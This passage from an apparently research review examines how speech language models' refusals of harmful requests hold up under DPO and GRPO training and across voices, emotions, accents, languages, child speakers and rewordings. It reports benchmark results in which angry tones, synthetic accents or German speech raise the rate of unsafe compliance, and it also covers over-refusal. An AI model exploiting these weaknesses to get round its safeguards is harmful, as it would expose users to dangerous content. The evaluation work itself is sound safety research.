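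Other text experiments confirm that DPO can make over-refusal worse. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO made an already safe model safer but lowered its accuracy on an over-refusal test from 91.84% to 80.67%. With pairs selected by a standard sampling method, safety reached 100% but accuracy on that test fell to 51.82%. *Suan* (2026) likewise found that standard methods of DPO's kind often lead to over-refusal and less useful answers. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute some of the problem to overfitting, because models learn the preferred and dispreferred answers unevenly. They adjust how strongly training acts on each answer to correct this. For speech, the simplest precaution is to include enough pairs in which the refusal is the dispreferred answer.

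### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can use more than two answers at a time. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model produces several answers to a prompt, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the answers that beat the group average more likely. The scoring rule can penalise needless refusals directly. One version in *InvThink* (2025) scores an answer by how safe it is and subtracts 0.3 if the model refuses a safe prompt. A helpful, completely safe answer then scores 1 and a needless refusal scores 0.7. Without the penalty, both would score 1, and training would not favour the helpful answer.

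GRPO has the same difficulty as DPO when refusals are rare. If every answer in a group complies with a harmful request and gets the same score, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A milder form of this problem occurred in the text experiments in *CHASE* (2026), where the model trained with GRPO refused disguised harmful requests only occasionally. *CHASE* then used the best of these refusals for supervised fine-tuning, which made the refusals consistent. The fine-tuning data also included ordinary helpful answers to limit over-refusal.

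*SafeGRPO* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to safety in a model that takes images. In speech, the reinforcement learning work that *Rebellion* (2025) reviews taught models to reason about audio. The same search found no later study that measured how reinforcement learning affects ordinary spoken refusals.

Researchers could fill this gap for DPO with a fairly small experiment. They would take a speech model that has already learned refusals from supervised training and train one copy with DPO on spoken pairs in both directions. They would train a second copy on the preferred answers alone, using the same number of supervised steps. If the DPO copy refused fewer harmless questions while giving harmful answers at the same rate, the improvement could be attributed to the dispreferred answers.

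## Do the refusals hold for new voices and new phrasings?

A model that refuses its training requests may have learned something narrower than its developers intended. It might refuse because it recognises a particular text-to-speech system or a familiar phrase, and then comply when a real user asks for the same thing in another way. Users can differ from the training data in four respects:

- **A new synthetic voice**, from a TTS system used in training or from a different one.
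- **A real human voice.**
- **A new manner of speaking**, such as an accent, an emotion, a child's voice or background noise.
- **A new wording**, either of the spoken request or of the written instruction beside it.

Most published tests vary only one or two of these, and nearly all use finished models. They can show where refusals fail, but not whether safety data would fix the failures. Recordings deliberately altered to defeat refusals are a separate problem, and a model that refuses harmful requests in every ordinary voice may still fail on them.

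### Speaker emotion

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of manner of speaking in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*. They had one TTS system, CosyVoice 2, read each of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench in a neutral tone and in five emotions at three intensities, which made 8,320 recordings (520 × 16). They used acted emotional speech from a public collection as the reference for each tone and kept the speaker's characteristics fixed. If fewer than three annotators agreed on a recording's emotion and intensity, the team remade it.

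Ten speech models received each recording with a written prompt to respond to it, and also received the original requests as text. The first figure in each cell below is the non-refusal rate, the percentage of answers without a stock refusal phrase such as "I am sorry". The second is the unsafe rate, the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged to follow the request and give harmful information. Figures for the five emotions are averages over the three intensities.

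| Model | Text | Neutral | Angry | Disgusted | Fearful | Happy | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.96 / 2.31 | 6.92 / 1.54 | 2.95 / 1.15 | 4.87 / 2.11 | 5.51 / 1.47 | 4.94 / 1.99 | 4.68 / 2.76 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.92 / 0.96 | 0.38 / 0.19 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.64 / 0.25 | 0.70 / 0.26 | 0.70 / 0.25 | 0.32 / 0.38 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2.69 / 2.88 | 2.88 / 0.38 | 1.73 / 0.38 | 3.59 / 0.64 | 3.14 / 1.03 | 3.97 / 0.71 | 2.18 / 0.83 |
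| SALMONN 7B | 19.81 / 23.65 | 82.69 / 34.23 | 91.28 / 22.31 | 86.60 / 28.08 | 89.61 / 21.73 | 86.19 / 32.18 | 85.32 / 30.19 |
| SALMONN 13B | 30.38 / 48.46 | 79.62 / 72.88 | 71.47 / 70.77 | 75.77 / 81.03 | 74.04 / 72.88 | 76.80 / 71.15 | 73.46 / 72.56 |
| Typhoon-audio | 56.35 / 45.19 | 84.23 / 64.04 | 78.72 / 71.79 | 78.65 / 67.76 | 79.74 / 67.50 | 78.01 / 68.85 | 78.21 / 69.29 |
| SpeechGPT | 8.85 / 19.04 | 34.62 / 17.50 | 22.31 / 12.82 | 30.39 / 14.87 | 30.77 / 14.36 | 28.98 / 14.48 | 30.58 / 16.35 |
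| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 1.15 / 1.15 | 5.19 / 3.27 | 23.72 / 8.01 | 9.61 / 5.58 | 10.32 / 4.62 | 7.31 / 4.68 | 4.62 / 3.14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.88 / 2.12 | 3.65 / 1.73 | 3.97 / 3.01 | 4.49 / 3.14 | 4.04 / 2.63 | 4.74 / 3.14 | 3.78 / 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.92 / 1.35 | 8.46 / 3.08 | 9.49 / 2.76 | 13.01 / 4.81 | 9.81 / 2.89 | 11.03 / 3.98 | 7.82 / 2.82 |

Averaged over all six tones, nine of the ten models refused less often in speech than in text, but only six gave unsafe answers more often. SALMONN 7B's non-refusal rate rose from 20% in text to 87% in speech, while its unsafe rate rose only from 24% to 28%. Most of the answers without a refusal didn't help the person asking, perhaps because the model had misunderstood.

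No emotion was the most dangerous for every model. Eight models gave unsafe answers more often to the five emotions combined than to the neutral tone, but the difference was under two percentage points in all of them except Typhoon-audio. The safest models gave too few unsafe answers to rank the emotions. Qwen2.5-Omni, for example, gave one across 520 neutral recordings and six across 1,560 sad ones.

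MiniCPM-o-2.6 shows the clearest real difference between tones of voice. Of its 520 answers at each level of anger, 18 (3.46%) were unsafe for mild anger, 19 (3.65%) for moderate anger and 88 (16.92%) for strong anger. A developer who tested it only with calm voices would have missed this increase.

Feng and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that medium intensity often poses the greatest risk. For each model, they compared intensities only for the emotion that had produced the highest unsafe rate. Medium was the worst level in five models, low in two and high in two, and Qwen2.5-Omni scored the same on all three. Several of the differences amount to a handful of answers.

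Developers can generate emotional speech as easily as neutral speech, so they could readily make safety data that targets a gap like MiniCPM's, but nobody has yet shown that such data closes the gap.

### Accents and languages

Two tests with synthetic voices and one with real speakers give different impressions of how much accent matters.

Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025) report the largest effect in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*. They also used the AdvBench requests, and tested five speech models with two kinds of accented English. When the TTS voices had been trained on English from places such as Kenya, Singapore and Australia, the models gave unsafe answers to 2.54% of requests on average. The rate was 11.42% when the voices had been trained on another language, such as Japanese or Arabic, and then read English text.

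The second kind of voice may be a poor substitute for a person with a foreign accent. A Japanese TTS voice applies Japanese sounds to English spelling, which may garble the word that makes a request harmful. Roh and colleagues suggest that small transcription errors could help requests get past a model's safeguards.

*VoxSafeBench* found almost no drop in refusals of harmful requests when clean speech was replaced with recordings that mixed accents, ages, emotions and background noise. In English, no model's refusal rate fell by more than 0.7 points. The largest drop in Chinese was 3.4 points, for Gemini 3 Flash. But the benchmark's speech-recognition filter removed 9.2% of the African English clips and 6.8% of the Indian English ones, and the discarded clips are the ones a speech model would be most likely to mishear. The results are also averages over many kinds of voice, which could hide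 a weakness for one of them.

Savoldi and colleagues compared real native and non-native speakers of English. They measured each difference with a rank correlation, which is 0 if neither group tends to get worse answers and 1 if non-native speakers always do. The difference was negligible or not statistically significant in five of eight models, and small in Gemma 4 and Voxtral. It reached 0.346 in GPT-realtime-2, mainly because that model more often misunderstood non-native speakers and gave harmless but irrelevant answers. They also found no consistent difference between men and women. Their non-native speakers were proficient researchers, so the result may not extend to people with stronger accents. Still, it suggests that unnatural voices account for much of the 11.42%.

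Language makes a larger and more consistent difference. In tests by Roh and colleagues, models gave unsafe answers to 2.02% of spoken English requests and 12.31% of spoken German ones. For written requests, the rates were 2.38% and 3.92%, so the gap between German and English was much wider in speech. The spoken German results ranged from 5.58% in Ultravox to 20.67% in MERaLiON. For Portuguese, the rates for speech and text were nearly equal.

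The pattern is the same with real voices. Across the eight models in RedVox, 5.1% of answers to English requests were unsafe, compared with 10.0% in the other four languages. Voxtral went from 14% in English to 28% in both Spanish and French. Speaking the harmful content instead of writing it also raised the odds of a harmful or controversial answer 1.7 to 1.9 times as much in Italian, German and Spanish as in English. Spoken safety data in English alone would therefore be a poor guide to a model's safety in other languages.

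### Children's voices

A model should refuse a harmful request whoever makes it. If the speaker sounds like a child, it should also respond differently to some requests that would be harmless from an adult, such as how to use a power drill.

In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals hold across voices in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Their benchmark imitates an assistant in smart glasses, which receives a short video from the wearer's viewpoint and a spoken request. Using a tenth of the 2,902 items, they had five synthetic child and adult voices read the same harmful requests. The model failed to refuse between 68.3% and 72.1% of the time, with no significant difference between any two voices. When the request could hurt the speaker, it complied with both child voices 80.6% of the time.

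*VoxSafeBench* tested whether models adapt their answers when a child makes a request that suits only adults. Gemini 3 Pro acknowledged the child and adapted its answer in 39.5% of cases, and Qwen3-Omni in 0.5%, although Qwen3-Omni could tell a child from an adult 90% of the time when asked directly. When the words "The speaker is a child" were added in writing, Gemini 3 Pro adapted in 85.0% of cases. The models could usually detect a child's voice and adapt when told the speaker was a child, but they often failed to adapt based on the voice alone.

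Real children may be harder to recognise than synthetic ones. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, played recordings of children under 13 to three models, which judged the speaker to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses. One failure came from a software library that encoded the audio twice without warning, after which the model placed children aged 5 to 10 in their thirties and forties. Tests of refusals across voices should therefore include a check that the recordings reach the model intact.

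### What training studies show about new voices

Of the studies that trained models on spoken refusals, *SpeechGuard* offers the best evidence of transfer to real voices, because its models were trained on synthetic speech and tested on harmful questions read by 15 people. But the test did not include synthetic versions of the same questions, so it cannot show how much the change of voice reduced safety. Alexos and colleagues used a much weaker test of 66 held-out synthetic prompts, on which a model that had partly learned to refuse the sound of its training voices would score just as well.

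A related training study suggests that worry is realistic. In *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio to adapt their answers to the speaker's age, gender or emotion. They used 9,000 synthetic recordings, with a different TTS system for each trait. They repeated the gender test with voices from the other two systems. The table gives the share of answers that suited the speaker.

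| Model | Before training | Google voices, used to train this skill | OpenAI voices, used to train another skill | New voices from Typecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 12.5% | 96.5% | 75.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 15.0% | 96.5% | 90.0% | 92.0% |

Yang and colleagues found that the two models did equally well on the original voices, but Kimi-Audio lost more than 20 points when the TTS system changed. A high score on familiar voices can therefore hide a large loss on new ones, and the loss varies by model. Refusals of harmful requests should be less fragile, because they depend on the words rather than the sound of the voice.

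The same study shows why researchers should hold out voices and topics separately. On 70 children's questions about risky activities, such as fixing a lamp or cutting food with a knife, suitable answers rose from 7% to 97% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 4% to 99% in Kimi-Audio. The questions were not in the training data, but the child voices apparently came from the same set of 11 used in training, so the gains show that the models can handle new questions from familiar voices.

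It is unclear how many voices a refusal dataset needs. A search of work up to December 2026 found no study that varies the number of TTS voices in safety data. The nearest comparison is *ShiftySpeech* (2025), which studies fake speech detection. It found that errors fell as the number of training speakers rose from one to four, then levelled off, with the total number of training samples fixed. Four voices is at best a starting point for an experiment on refusals, because a detector has to learn what synthetic voices have in common, while a refusing model has to ignore voices altogether.

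Synthetic voices may be an acceptable substitute for human speakers in some tests. When three adults re-recorded some of the scripts in *VoxSafeBench*, average scores changed by no more than 3.2 points. But these scripts tested responses to emotion, background sound and bystanders, not refusals of openly harmful requests, and the re-recordings included no accents or child speakers.

### New wordings and new kinds of harm

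Changing the request can matter far more than changing the voice. Qwen2.5-Omni gave unsafe answers to under 0.4% of the AdvBench recordings in every emotion, but failed to refuse around 70% of the spoken requests in the smart-glasses test, whichever voice read them. The tests use different judges and one adds video, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but scoring alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. AdvBench requests are blunt and widely used in safety research, while the smart-glasses requests are everyday remarks about people and objects in view.

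Han and colleagues also asked the models what each request was for and whom it could hurt. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B identified 33.0% of all requests as harmful but answered them anyway, and it neither identified as harmful nor refused another 43.6%. More refusal examples might fix the first problem, but fixing the second would also require the model to recognise kinds of harm it currently misses.

A test needs unseen categories of harm as well as reworded prompts. Suppose the training data covers fraud and weapons. A model that refuses "How do I launder money?" may also refuse "What's a good way to make dirty cash look clean?", because both concern a topic it has learned to refuse. That is little evidence that it will refuse a request to track a former partner's phone. A model can refuse reworded prompts using only a list of forbidden topics, but it needs some general notion of harm to refuse requests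 in unseen categories.

The written instruction that accompanies the audio can cause a less obvious problem. Lin and colleagues paired every harmful recording with the same sentence: "Please generate detailed steps for the question in the audio." A fixed instruction makes experiments easier to compare, but in training it can become part of what triggers a refusal.

Consider a mix with 1,000 harmful recordings and 1,000 harmless ones, all accompanied by "Answer the question in the audio". The other 98,000 speech examples have different instructions or none, and never end in a refusal. Then

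$$P(\text{refusal}\mid\text{this instruction})=\frac{1{,}000}{2{,}000}=50\%,\qquad P(\text{refusal}\mid\text{any other input})=0\%.$$

The model can fit this data perfectly by refusing only when it detects both harmful content and the familiar sentence, because no training example penalises it for answering a harmful recording without that sentence. Its refusals would then be limited to recordings accompanied by the sentence, and a test that reused the sentence would not reveal this limit.

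Safety gains sometimes apply only to the format used in training. In experiments by Yang, Qu and colleagues, full-answer tuning made Qwen2-Audio safer only in that format, while first-word training made it safer in every mode. The obvious precaution is to vary the instruction, sometimes leave it out, and use the same range of instructions with harmful and harmless recordings. But some instructions should change the answer. For example, the model should transcribe a threatening voicemail if a user asks it to.

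### A hold-out test

A good test would change one thing at a time. Before generating any training data, researchers would set aside some voices, at least one whole TTS system, some styles of wording and some categories of harm. They would also remove those harm categories from written safety examples and preference pairs. Then they would compare each condition below with the reference condition.

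| Condition | What is new | What a rise in harmful answers would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | only the individual requests | – |
| New voice | a voice from a TTS system used in training | refusals depend on particular voices |
| New TTS system | every voice, and the software behind it | refusals depend on the sound of certain software |
| Human readers | real speech | refusals depend on speech being synthetic |
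| New manner | one accent, emotion, age group or type of noise | safety data covers too narrow a range of speech |
| New wording | phrasing of the request | refusals depend on familiar phrases |
| New instruction | the written text beside the audio, or its absence | refusals depend on one input format |
| New harm category | the type of harm | the model has learned a list of topics |

The backbone's own safety training will already have covered many of these categories, so researchers also need a copy of the model adapted to speech without the added safety data. For condition $c$, let $A^0_c$ be that copy's harmful-answer rate and $A_c$ the rate of the model with safety data. If the data helps in the reference condition, the share of its benefit that carries over is

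$$K_c=\frac{A^0_c-A_c}{A^0_{\text{ref}}-A_{\text{ref}}}$$

Suppose safety data lowers the rate from 40% to 4% in the reference condition, and from 45% to 18% with a new TTS system. Then $K_c$ is 27/36, or 75%, so the safety data keeps most of its effect on the new voices. A researcher who looked only at the final 18% might conclude that the safety data had failed on them.

Every condition also needs matched harmless questions, read by the same voices, to catch a model that refuses every child or every unfamiliar accent. Neither the emotion study nor RedVox measured over-refusal. *AOR-Bench* varies the speaker's gender, emotion and speed on harmless recordings, but it generates all its speech with one TTS system.

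The voice conditions should use the same requests, so that differences in wording do not obscure the effect of the voice. With 500 harmful requests per condition, a measured rate of 5% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. Recording 50 requests in ten voices would give a less precise estimate, because the model tends to respond similarly to the same request. Researchers should also have the model transcribe each recording, and then report the results with and without misheard requests, instead of excluding speakers in advance because the model may mishear them.

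Savoldi and colleagues suggest making better use of scarce human recordings through a hosted service, where developers would submit models for testing and the volunteers' voices would never become public. The service could also test models on requests where the speaker, wording and type of harm are all new at once, as they often will be in real use.
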